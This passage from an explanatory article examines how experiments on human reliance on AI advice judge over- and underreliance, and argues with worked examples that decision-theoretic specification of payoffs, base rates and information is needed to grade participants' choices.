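# Specifying payoffs and the decision problem in experiments on reliance on AI

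## Reliance experiments and the parts of a decision problem

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's recommendation and then makes the final decision. AI systems advise doctors in breast cancer screening and lenders on loans in this way. The hope is that the person and the AI will do better together than either would alone, because each can catch some of the other's mistakes. But a review of 106 experiments, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

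Researchers often attribute the shortfall to reliance, which means following the AI's advice. They conclude that people follow the AI too much (overreliance) or too little (underreliance), and they test whether explanations, confidence displays and other aids can bring reliance to the right level.

Those verdicts depend on what level of reliance counts as right, which many studies determine from outcomes. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), give the common definition that people rely appropriately when they agree with the AI where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. They add that the literature has no settled definition. Decision theory instead judges reliance by the problem the participant faced, that is, what might have been true, what information was on the screen, and what each answer would earn. The two standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same person.

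### What happens in an experiment

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical reliance experiment. The researchers recruited 200 paid participants through the online research platform Prolific and gave each 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some made up by crowd workers. Participants first read a review without help, marked it as genuine or fake, and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction, and half of them also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced it. All participants could then keep or change their first answer. The researchers gave no feedback during the 16 reviews, and paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for every correct decision.

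The sequence of answer, advice and revision comes from older psychological research on how people use advice from other people, and it is now the usual design. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Four experiments showed the advice from the start, and a few used both designs.

Mishra and colleagues showed participants the AI's advice from the start, so there was no first answer to revise. Each of the 240 participants saw 16 used-car listings, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. The AI was right on 12 of the 16 listings. Every participant received £2.50, regardless of how well they judged.

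Payment varies a good deal between studies. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed 120 fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The researchers announced a bonus of up to £0.50 for accuracy and then paid it to everyone.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

When participants see the advice from the start, each trial has four possible outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and the participant can follow or reject it. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict followed the advice on about 68% of the trials where it was right and about 56% of those where it was wrong. Their decisions were correct 61.8% of the time.

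These people overrelied by the outcome-based definition, since they accepted more than half of the bad advice. They also underrelied, since they rejected about a third of the good advice. Someone who agreed with the AI on every listing would have accepted all of the bad advice, the worst possible score for overreliance, but would have been correct 75% of the time. The best group in the experiment was correct 66.9% of the time.

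Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe the same contradiction in earlier studies. A team that is more accurate than the unaided human but less accurate than the AI alone has apparently followed the AI too little, yet by case counts most of its lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice. They attribute this to the definition, which does not separate forming a belief about how likely the AI is to be right from choosing well given that belief. The definition also treats all mistakes alike. Wrongly following the AI counts the same whether the AI was about as likely to be right as the participant or clearly less likely.

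When advice is on screen from the start, it is also unclear whether a participant who agrees with the AI followed it or reached the same answer independently. Schemmer and colleagues therefore collected a first answer before showing the advice. With two possible answers, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The researchers set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person instead abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, the change is hard to describe as reliance on either.

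The other four combinations make up the standard outcome-based measure. The counts below are for a hypothetical participant who judged 100 cases and disagreed with the AI on 40.

| First answer | AI's advice | What the participant does | Name of the case | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance | 15 |
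| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance | 3 |

"Overreliance" is here the name of a single event, a switch from a right answer to wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues likewise use "under-reliance" for incorrect self-reliance. They build two rates from the counts. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that the participant took up after a wrong first answer:

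$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}} = \frac{10}{10+15} = 40\%$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the participant resisted after a right first answer:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{overreliance}} = \frac{12}{12+3} = 80\%$$

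Both rates range from 0 to 100%, and a participant who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a theoretical goal that hardly anyone will reach, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

When participants fall short of the goal, the two rates do not determine who relied better. Suppose that the invented participant and the AI were both right on 45 of the 60 cases where they agreed, and that the participant kept those answers. Then the participant's first answers were right on 60 cases, the AI's on 70, and the participant's final answers on 67. If the participant had switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement, relative self-reliance would have been zero, but 70 final answers would have been correct. Ranking the two patterns requires knowing the number of cases behind each rate and the loss from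 each kind of mistake, which the rates do not include.

Researchers do not agree on what to call the cases. Raees and Papangelis list all eight combinations of right or wrong initial answer, AI advice and final answer under three conventions now in use. When the person starts out wrong, the AI agrees and the person stays wrong, the trial counts as overreliance under the oldest convention and as "detrimental reliance" under the third, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out.

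In the hotel experiment, relative AI reliance without highlighting was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Schemmer and colleagues read the first figure as "a severe share of under-reliance on AI". That is accurate as a count of incorrect self-reliance, but not as a judgement that participants should have followed the AI more. The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while the participants' own first answers were right 55.5% of the time. With only two possible answers, one side must be right in every disagreement, so the participants, who were more accurate overall, were also right in more of the disagreements. They could barely tell good advice from bad, since they switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28%. People in that position would have earned the most by never switching, which means a relative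 AI reliance of zero. The participants' accuracy after the advice was 53.94%, a little lower than before it, though Schemmer and colleagues found no significant difference between assisted and unassisted accuracy.

### The parts of a decision problem

The case counts don't describe the task in a way that would let someone work out the best answer in advance. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) supply such a description, which they call a decision problem, in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. The table lists its parts, with the hotel reviews as the example.

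| Part | Meaning | In the hotel-review experiment |
|---|---|---|
| State, $\theta$ | The fact that is uncertain when the participant decides and that determines the score | Whether the review is fake |
| Action, $a$ | The response the participant picks from the permitted ones | The final answer, "fake" or "genuine" |
| Signal, $v$ | Everything on the screen that bears on the state | The text, the AI's prediction, any highlighting |
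| Data-generating model, $\pi(v,\theta)$ | The joint probability distribution of signals and states from which the trials come | The way the researchers picked the 16 reviews |
| Prior, $p(\theta)$ | The probability of each state before the participant sees any signal | One half fake, one half genuine |
| Scoring rule, $S(a,\theta)$ | The score or payment for each combination of action and state | 12 cents if the answer is correct, nothing if not |

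An action can be a number as well as a choice between two options. For example, if a study asks participants for the probability that a flight will be delayed, the action is the probability they enter. Researchers must be able to establish the state so that they can score the action against it. Studies of emotional reactions therefore fall outside the definition.

The data-generating model is the easiest part to overlook. It assigns a probability to each pair of signal and state, and summing over the signals gives the prior, $p(\theta)=\sum_v \pi(v,\theta)$. It describes the experiment and may differ from the world outside. Von Felten and colleagues told participants that dengue is very rare in Europe, but chose the cases by whether the AI had diagnosed them correctly, taking 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each of two AI models.

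Given all the parts, one can calculate the normative decision, which is the action with the highest expected score given the information the participant had. The calculation has two steps. The first is to work out the posterior $q$, the probability of each state once the signal is known, by Bayes' rule:

$$q(\theta)=\frac{\pi(v,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\pi(v,\theta')}$$

In words: take all the cases in which this signal appears, and ask in what fraction of them the state is $\theta$. The second step is to average the score of each possible action over the states, weighting by $q$, and to choose the action with the highest average:

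$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$$

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the idea with an umbrella. Participants see a weather forecast and decide whether to take one along. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 days of forecasts and weather look like this:

| | Rain | Dry | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of showers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Forecast of clear sky | 3 | 57 | 60 |

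The prior probability of rain is 15%. The posterior is 12 out of 40, or 30%, after a forecast of showers and 3 out of 60, or 5%, after a forecast of clear sky. Suppose a person loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella in any weather, 10 points for getting caught in the rain without one, and nothing for going without one on a dry day. After a forecast of showers, the average loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points without the umbrella and 1 point with it, so the normative decision is to carry it. After a forecast of clear sky, the average loss without the umbrella is 0.5 points, so the normative decision is to leave it at home.

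On 28 of the 40 days with a forecast of showers, it stays dry. A researcher who judged decisions by the weather would count 28 errors by someone who correctly took an umbrella on all 40 days. On three other days, someone who correctly left the umbrella at home gets soaked. Which decision is correct also depends on the penalty for a soaking. If it were only 2 points, leaving the umbrella at home after a forecast of showers would lose 0.6 points on average and would be the better choice. Participants who never learned the penalty have to guess it, and those who guess differently are solving different decision problems.

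The same arithmetic applies to the AI's advice in the hotel experiment. The AI called eight of the 16 reviews fake and eight genuine, and each group contained four fakes and four genuine reviews. When the AI predicted "fake", the posterior probability of a fake was therefore 50%, the same as the prior, so the prediction alone contained no information about the review. Before the researchers selected the reviews, the AI's accuracy was 86%. Had the trials kept that accuracy, with errors spread evenly over fakes and genuine reviews, the posterior would have been 86%, and a person who is right 55% of the time should nearly always have switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants a general idea of the AI but no figures on its performance, so participants did not know its accuracy on the trials, which determines whether they switched too rarely.

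Before researchers can conclude that people rely too much on AI, they must therefore determine which parts of the decision problem they need to specify and which they need to tell participants.

### Where the standard comes from

The concepts of states, actions and scores come from statistical decision theory. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they assign probabilities to the states and maximise their expected score. The concept of signals comes from information economics, which uses a joint distribution of signals and states to represent what a person can learn before acting.

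Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, proposed the definition informally in June 2023, in a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She complained that research on data visualisation and AI advice constantly referred to better decisions without defining a decision. Her definition included an uncertain state, a set of actions and a scoring rule, and she added signals for studies that compare interfaces. She also warned that researchers often pay participants by one rule and grade them by another. Gelman objected in the comments that people also make decisions under certainty. Hullman agreed, but asked what an interface would convey in such a study if the state were already fixed.

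Two papers formalized the sketch, and both were out as preprints by January 2024. Guo and colleagues applied it to reliance, with the choice between one's own answer and the AI's as the action. Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline made it a minimum standard for the whole field in a 2024 preprint, later published at CHI 2025, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Under this standard, researchers must give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to identify the normative decision before they blame poor performance on a bias or flaw in the participants.

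The standard uses a rational person as a benchmark, without assuming that participants are rational or nearly so. If even a rational person could not have found the best answer from what the study provided, a participant's failure to find it is not evidence of a flaw in the participant. Researchers who reject Bayesian decision theory can use another benchmark, but Hullman and colleagues ask them to defend it with equal rigour.

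Participants also do not need the full data-generating model, which would be infeasible to provide for a task with free text or dozens of case features. Researchers can instead give them worked examples with the true answers, and the normative decision is then whatever a rational person would choose after studying those examples. This helps less when there are few examples. Schemmer and colleagues gave their participants two training reviews with feedback, from which even a perfect reasoner could learn very little about how often the AI was right.

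## How the costs of errors decide when to follow the AI

In the umbrella example, a 30% chance of rain justified carrying an umbrella when a soaking cost 10 points, but not when it cost 2. The better choice changes at some probability of rain between 0% and 100%, and the costs of the two possible errors determine that probability. The same is true of any yes/no decision, including one where an AI has given advice.

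### The threshold

Call the state "yes" if it rains, the flight is late or the patient has the disease. Someone who acts as if the state is "yes" when it is "no" makes a false positive, or false alarm. Someone who acts as if it is "no" when it is "yes" makes a false negative, or miss. The cost of each error is the score the person loses compared with the right action in the same state. With the action written first and the state second:

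$$C_{FP}=S(\text{no},\text{no})-S(\text{yes},\text{no}) \qquad C_{FN}=S(\text{yes},\text{yes})-S(\text{no},\text{yes})$$

Let $q$ be the posterior probability of "yes". Acting as if the state is "yes" goes wrong with probability $1-q$, so its expected cost is $(1-q)\,C_{FP}$. Acting as if it is "no" goes wrong with probability $q$, at an expected cost of $q\,C_{FN}$. Acting as if "yes" is therefore better when $q\,C_{FN} > (1-q)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to:

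$$q > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. In the umbrella example, a false alarm loses 1 point, for carrying the umbrella on a dry day. A soaking loses 10 points, but a miss counts as only 9 because carrying the umbrella would have lost 1 point anyway. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a soaking loses only 2 points, a miss counts as 1 and the threshold rises to 50%. This is why a 30% chance of rain was enough to justify carrying the umbrella in the first case but not in the second.

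The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if they are equal and 25% if a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, whether the amounts are pennies or thousands of pounds.

An AI's recommendation, like everything else on the screen, affects the decision through $q$. With a threshold of 25%, a person should follow the advice "disease" whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right, but should follow "no disease" only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. So a person who accepts nearly every positive recommendation and questions many of the negative ones may be applying one consistent rule. A single target level of trust fits both kinds of recommendation only if the two errors cost the same.

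### One decision under two sets of payoffs

Hullman and colleagues give a worked example in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. Participants see a flight's details and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, then choose whether to book. The scores, which could be in dollars, are below, with the cost of each error added in the last row.

| | No delay | Delay |
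|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.5 | −1 |
| Do not book | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Cost of the wrong choice | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The state "yes" means the flight is delayed, and the matching action is not to book. Turning down a punctual flight lowers the payoff by 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, and booking a delayed one lowers it by 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8. A participant should therefore book only if the chance of delay is below the threshold of 1.0/(1.0 + 1.8), or about 36%.

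The scores for right answers also affect the threshold. Someone who looked only at the two penalties, 0.5 and 1, would put the threshold at one third and turn down a flight with a 35% chance of delay. But booking that flight scores −0.025 on average, slightly better than the −0.045 for turning it down.

Hullman and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which participants start with 10 dollars and lose 50 cents for every error of either kind. The two kinds of error then cost the same, so the threshold is 50%.

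Suppose the AI predicts "no delay", the chance of delay given all the information on the screen is 40%, and the participant follows the advice and books the flight. If either error costs 50 cents, booking loses 0.4 × 50 = 20 cents on average and not booking loses 0.6 × 50 = 30 cents, so the participant was right to book. Under the payoffs in the table, booking scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.10 on average and not booking scores −0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = +0.02. The same choice, based on the same information, is now overreliance on the AI.

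A count of right and wrong advice would miss the difference. If the participant books 100 such flights, 40 of them will be late, and the count will show 40 cases of following wrong advice under either set of payoffs. In the equal-cost study, which is invented, the researchers use a count of this kind. They find that explanations raise the rate at which participants follow wrong advice, and conclude that explanations promote overreliance. Part of that rate may consist of sensible bookings that turned out badly, like the umbrellas carried on dry days. (The invented study also has a flaw in the information it gives participants, which is a separate problem.)

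### How much a wrong choice loses

Payoffs also determine how serious a mistake is. The average loss from choosing the wrong action is the distance between the posterior and the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two costs:

$$\text{expected loss} = \left|\,q-\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}\,\right| \times (C_{FP}+C_{FN})$$

This follows from subtracting one expected cost from the other in the derivation above. For the flight with a 40% chance of delay, the average loss from making the worse choice under the unequal payoffs is 0.12, the difference between +0.02 and −0.10. The next table shows the better choice for several chances of delay and the average loss from making the other one.

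| Chance of delay | Unequal payoffs: better choice | Loss if wrong | Equal costs: better choice | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Book | 0.72 | Book | 0.40 |
| 30% | Book | 0.16 | Book | 0.20 |
| 36% | Do not book | 0.008 | Book | 0.14 |
| 40% | Do not book | 0.12 | Book | 0.10 |
| 60% | Do not book | 0.68 | Do not book | 0.10 |
| 90% | Do not book | 1.52 | Do not book | 0.40 |

Under the unequal payoffs, booking at a 36% chance of delay is a mistake that costs less than a cent, while booking at a 90% chance costs 190 times as much. Both count equally toward the error rate. If many trials fall near the threshold, participants can therefore have a high error rate but lose almost nothing. Two interfaces with the same error rate can also lead to very different losses for their users.

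The table also shows that the best action differs between the two sets of payoffs only when the chance of delay is between 36% and 50%. Outside that range, the choice of payoffs doesn't affect whether a decision counts as overreliance. For example, a participant who books a flight that is 90% likely to be late because the AI predicted no delay is overrelying on the AI under both sets. Leaving payoffs unstated is most harmful in studies with difficult trials, which reliance studies often use on purpose because people don't need advice on easy ones.

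### When a study states no costs

Most researchers who don't state the costs of errors score answers by accuracy. That gives both errors the same cost and puts the threshold at 50%. Participants don't know this and may have other costs in mind.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, the fixed payment made neither error worse than the other. One participant might consider the errors equally bad. Another might think like a buyer and consider overpaying four times as bad as passing up a fair deal. This second participant should judge a price too high whenever the chance that it is too high exceeds 20%. Suppose the AI's 75% accuracy held for both of its verdicts, "reasonable" and "too high", and neither participant could add anything from their own knowledge. A price that the AI calls reasonable would then have a 25% chance of being too high, so the first participant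 should always accept that verdict and the second should always reject it.

Each of them would be making the normative decision for their own costs, but if scored by accuracy, the second one underrelies badly. In a sample with equal numbers of both, people would appear to follow the verdict "reasonable" half the time, although neither kind of person does this. Hullman and colleagues call this "heterogeneity by design" and recommend giving participants a scoring rule even when the scores do not affect their pay.

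Differences in costs can also distort comparisons between interfaces. An explanation that draws attention to a car's high mileage might lead people to reject more of the AI's "reasonable" verdicts, either by changing their beliefs about the price or just by making overpaying seem worse. Guo and colleagues warn that researchers who cannot separate the sources of poor performance may work on the wrong remedy. A better display of the AI's confidence would not help someone who already believes the right probability but has a different threshold.

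There is good evidence that professionals assign unequal costs to misses and false alarms, and that these costs vary between professionals. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied pneumonia diagnoses in 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so differences in results mostly reflected the radiologists and not their patients. The researchers counted a miss when a patient went home undiagnosed and came back with pneumonia within ten days. They then fitted a model to estimate each radiologist's skill at reading X-rays and the cost that radiologist assigned to a miss relative to a false alarm.

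On average, the radiologists acted as if a missed pneumonia were 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th. By the threshold formula, the average radiologist should diagnose pneumonia once its probability passes 13%, while the thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles are about 15% and 11%. All three are far below the 50% that accuracy scoring implies. If an experimenter showed these radiologists X-rays with a 20% chance of pneumonia and scored them on accuracy, they would diagnose pneumonia, as they do at work, and be marked wrong on about four in five.

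We can't infer a person's error costs directly from how often they say "yes", though, because that also depends on their skill. Chan and colleagues attribute 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions to differences in skill. When misses are the costlier error, a radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately may have good reason to diagnose more patients, because more of their cases remain uncertain.

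The same problem arises when radiologists work with AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI system to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in over 100,000 scans. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. These groups may have differed in the costs they assigned to errors, in skill or in their beliefs about the AI. The acceptance rates alone don't show which of these differed, so they don't show whether the first group underrelied on the AI or the second overrelied on it. The rejection rate for positive findings also fell from 30% at the start to 12% by the second year, which could mean that the radiologists had learned to use the AI well or that they had stopped checking it.

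Some researchers deliberately leave the costs of errors unspecified so that participants can apply their own. This may seem more realistic, because a delay matters more to some travellers than to others. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants have no such costs, because nobody who judges a flight on a screen will miss an important event if it is late. Participants then differ because they make different guesses about the task, and their choices do not represent the values of real travellers. Hullman and colleagues do not object to studies of what people care about, provided that the researchers describe the choices without grading them.

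This reply is less convincing for professionals, who may well bring a threshold with them from work. In that case the researcher has to find out what it is. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed their experiment to make this possible. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. For each condition the radiologists gave a probability that it was present, and also decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The model assigns each radiologist their own cost ratio and states the threshold as odds:

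$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

A radiologist who recommends follow-up whenever they report a probability above 20% is acting as if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, because the odds at that threshold are 20 to 80. A researcher needs both the reported probability and the decision to tell whether someone rejected the AI's advice because they believed something different or because they weighed the errors differently. Agarwal and colleagues report that the radiologists' decisions matched the diagnosis of an expert panel 73.2% of the time. This figure treats a needless follow-up and a missed condition as equally bad.

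### Evidence on unequal costs

Stating the costs does not make everyone apply the same threshold. In a laboratory experiment with real money, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*) let 207 participants pay 5 dollars for protection against the draw of a black ball, which would otherwise cost them 20 dollars. A false alarm therefore costs 5 dollars and a miss costs a net 15, so to maximize average earnings, participants should buy protection when the chance of a black ball exceeds 25%. When participants knew the exact chance, 13% paid for protection at 10% and 70% did at 30%. But 29% began paying at chances of 15% or less.

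That is not necessarily an error, because for some people losing 20 dollars is more than four times as bad as losing 5. The threshold formula applies to a person who maximises the expected score, so a researcher who uses it to grade decisions made for money has to allow for attitudes to risk or measure them separately, as Ugarov and colleagues did with this task.

Other choices in the experiment were errors whatever the costs. In a later task, participants received a hint about the colour of the ball and knew how often its source wrongly reported each colour. Some sources could falsely report black but never falsely report white. When such a source reported white, the ball was certainly white and protection wasted money, yet 28% of participants bought it. On average, they put the chance of a black ball about 21 percentage points too high. The researchers could trace the mistake to these beliefs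 because they had stated the costs and asked participants how likely a black ball was.

The signals in that experiment were warnings, not AI advice, and the dollar amounts never changed. In professional tennis, the costs of errors did change. From 2006, players could challenge an official's call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. Correcting a wrong "in" call settled the point, but a wrong "out" call had already stopped play, so the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which could start a new dispute.

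Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' first calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 matches with it. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher under review. When a ball landed inside the line by no more than 20 mm, officials wrongly called it "out" less often under review, by 4.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy near the line hardly changed. The officials behaved as if a mistaken "out" call had become the worse error, and they called close balls "in" more often. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so other differences between the matches could have contributed, but the pattern held when the researchers controlled for ball speed, score and match characteristics. Within matches, after a challenge exposed one type of mistake, officials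 also shifted their close calls away from it.

Whether the shift was an improvement again depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds of uncorrected error are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the officials' changed behaviour justifies spending about 32% more on the review system. But the changed behaviour makes the system worth less if an uncorrected "in" error is more than about four times as harmful as an uncorrected "out" error.

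Officials in these matches made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's output, so the data show how costs move a threshold but not how they change the use of advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) studied AI advice under unequal costs by simulating an expert who diagnoses heart disease, where a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. The expert's accuracy was 95% for most patients but only 60% for younger patients who had the disease. The study compared two AI advisers. TeamRules used the expert's weaknesses and habits of taking advice to choose when to give advice and what to recommend. The other adviser made a recommendation for every patient without taking the expert into account.

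With TeamRules, the expert made 17.6% more errors than when working alone, but the average loss per patient fell by 0.122, on a scale where a false alarm counts as 1. The loss fell because the expert missed far fewer cases of disease and almost all the extra errors were false alarms. With the other adviser, errors rose by 41.4% and the loss barely changed.

When TeamRules contradicted the expert, it nearly always recommended diagnosing a disease that the expert had ruled out, and it was right only 35% of the time. At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, that advice is still worth taking on average, because the threshold is a 25% chance of being right. But accepting all of it would look like severe overreliance in an outcome-based count, since the expert would have been wrong in almost two out of three disagreements. The results for separate groups of patients are consistent with the threshold. TeamRules'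 advice reduced the loss for younger patients, where it was right in 47% of disagreements, and slightly increased the loss for older patients, where it was right in 15%.

The simulation cannot show that people adjust to unequal costs in this way, because Wolczynski and colleagues assumed that the expert would be 1.5 times as likely as usual to accept advice to add a diagnosis and half as likely to accept advice to drop one. Measuring how people actually adjust would take an experiment that varies the penalty for each type of error while people use an AI's advice, which the tennis and warning studies do not do.

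Advice may also change the costs of errors. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation, and sees the defendant reoffend, may face more criticism than a judge who had the algorithm's support. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, represent this as an additional cost, $\Delta$, that the decision-maker bears for a miss made against the recommendation. When the algorithm recommends detention, the judge's threshold for detaining falls to:

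$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}+\Delta}$$

Suppose that detaining someone needlessly costs society 1 unit and a release that goes wrong costs 3, so judges should detain defendants whose risk is above 25%. If a release that goes wrong costs the judge another 4 units when the algorithm recommended detention, the judge's threshold drops to 1/8, or 12.5%. The judge then detains a defendant with a 20% risk, even after correctly combining the algorithm's recommendation with everything they learned in court. This is overreliance given society's costs, but it is the best decision given the judge's own, so training the judge to understand the algorithm better would not change it. McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the advice instead, so that the algorithm recommends detention less often or gives no recommendation when it is unsure. Their argument is theoretical, but Almog and colleagues cite consistent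 evidence from Albright's (2026) study of real bail decisions, in which lenient recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk was the same.

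## What participants know: base rates, AI accuracy and the information on screen

The costs of the two errors set a threshold, but to apply it a participant has to estimate $q$, the probability of "yes" given everything on the screen. Some researchers provide a single figure for this, such as "the AI is 80% accurate", but that is not enough to work out $q$.

### What "80% accurate" leaves open

Suppose an AI predicts "delay" for 80% of the flights that run late (its sensitivity) and "no delay" for 80% of the flights that run on time (its specificity). Its accuracy is 80% no matter how common delays are. The table shows the results for 1,000 flights at two base rates.

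| | Half of flights late | One in ten late |
|---|---|---|
| Late flights with the prediction "delay" | 400 | 80 |
| Punctual flights with the prediction "delay" | 100 | 180 |
| Chance of delay after the prediction "delay" | 400/500 = 80% | 80/260 = 31% |
| Late flights with the prediction "no delay" | 100 | 20 |
| Punctual flights with the prediction "no delay" | 400 | 720 |
| Chance of delay after the prediction "no delay" | 100/500 = 20% | 20/740 = 3% |

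If both errors carry the same penalty, a participant who sees "delay" should turn the flight down when half of all flights are late, and should book it when one in ten is. In the second case, booking is also the better choice under the flight payoffs from the previous section, where the threshold is 36%. Someone who ignores the AI and books every flight is then right 90% of the time, while someone who always follows it is right 80%. An outcome-based count would still treat the first person's rejection of 80 correct warnings as a mistake.

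The accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors divide between missed delays and false alarms. If half of flights are late, an AI that catches 60% of delays and never raises a false alarm is also 80% accurate, and its "delay" predictions are always right. If one flight in ten is late, an AI that never predicts a delay is 90% accurate. Participants therefore need either the base rate and both error rates, or the share of "delay" predictions and the share of "no delay" predictions that come true.

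People often mix these quantities up. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) describes the "inverse fallacy", in which physicians confuse how often a test is positive when the disease is present with how likely the disease is when the test is positive. If a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the cancer rate is 1%, a patient who tests positive has only about a 7% chance of having cancer.

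### Good decisions that turn out badly

Good AI advice can still turn out to be wrong. If half of flights are late and each AI prediction is 80% likely to be right, a participant with no other information should always follow the AI, and will be wrong on about 20 flights in 100. Under the outcome-based definition, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also gives, all 20 errors count as overreliance, even though following the AI was the best decision each time.

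Researchers have tried to judge reliance by rates instead of single trials. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that there is no agreed correct rate of accepting advice, and lists several substitutes. One of them treats reliance as excessive when people accept advice more often than the AI is right. By that criterion, our participant relies too much, because they accept every prediction from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Accepting a random 80% of the predictions would satisfy the criterion but lower the participant's accuracy to 68%, because out of every 100 predictions they would reject 16 correct ones and only 4 wrong ones.

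In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about people who keep their own answer. Suppose that when a caseworker and a risk model disagree, the caseworker is right 60% of the time. If both errors are equally bad, the caseworker should keep their own answer, even though the outcome will make this look like a mistake in 40% of those cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for how little the person knew when deciding.

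The two standards agree when a careful person could have found the answer from the information available. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. This error is good evidence of overreliance, at least if checking the code was worth the time. But even a careful person can't tell from a list of flight details whether a particular plane will be late.

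### The flaw in the flight study

To judge participants by the information they had, a researcher must be able to say what it was. The invented flight study in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, introduced earlier, does not allow this because participants never learn how often flights are late and get no feedback. They do learn that the AI was trained on past flights and is 80% accurate on the set from which the trials come. For each of 20 flights, they see its features, the AI's prediction and "the model's confidence in its prediction, ranging between 50% and 100%". One group also sees how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

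The confidence score is the estimated probability that the AI is right given the flight's features, $\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x)$. Hullman and colleagues object that a participant needs the probability given both the features and the AI's prediction $\hat{y}$, $\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x,\hat{y})$. The participant can't calculate the chance of delay without either that probability or a base rate and some knowledge of the AI's errors. They propose displaying the second probability and telling participants what it is. This would give participants the posterior directly, so they would no longer need the base rate, which might even confuse them.

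Taken literally, the mathematical part of this objection has a gap. Most prediction models are fixed functions, so the same features always produce the same prediction. If participants see every feature the model uses, then conditioning on the prediction as well adds nothing:

$$\hat{y}=f(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x,\hat{y})=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

If the AI predicts "delay" for flights with a certain set of features, and 80% of those predictions are right, then 80% of those flights are late, so the original score was already the posterior probability of a delay.

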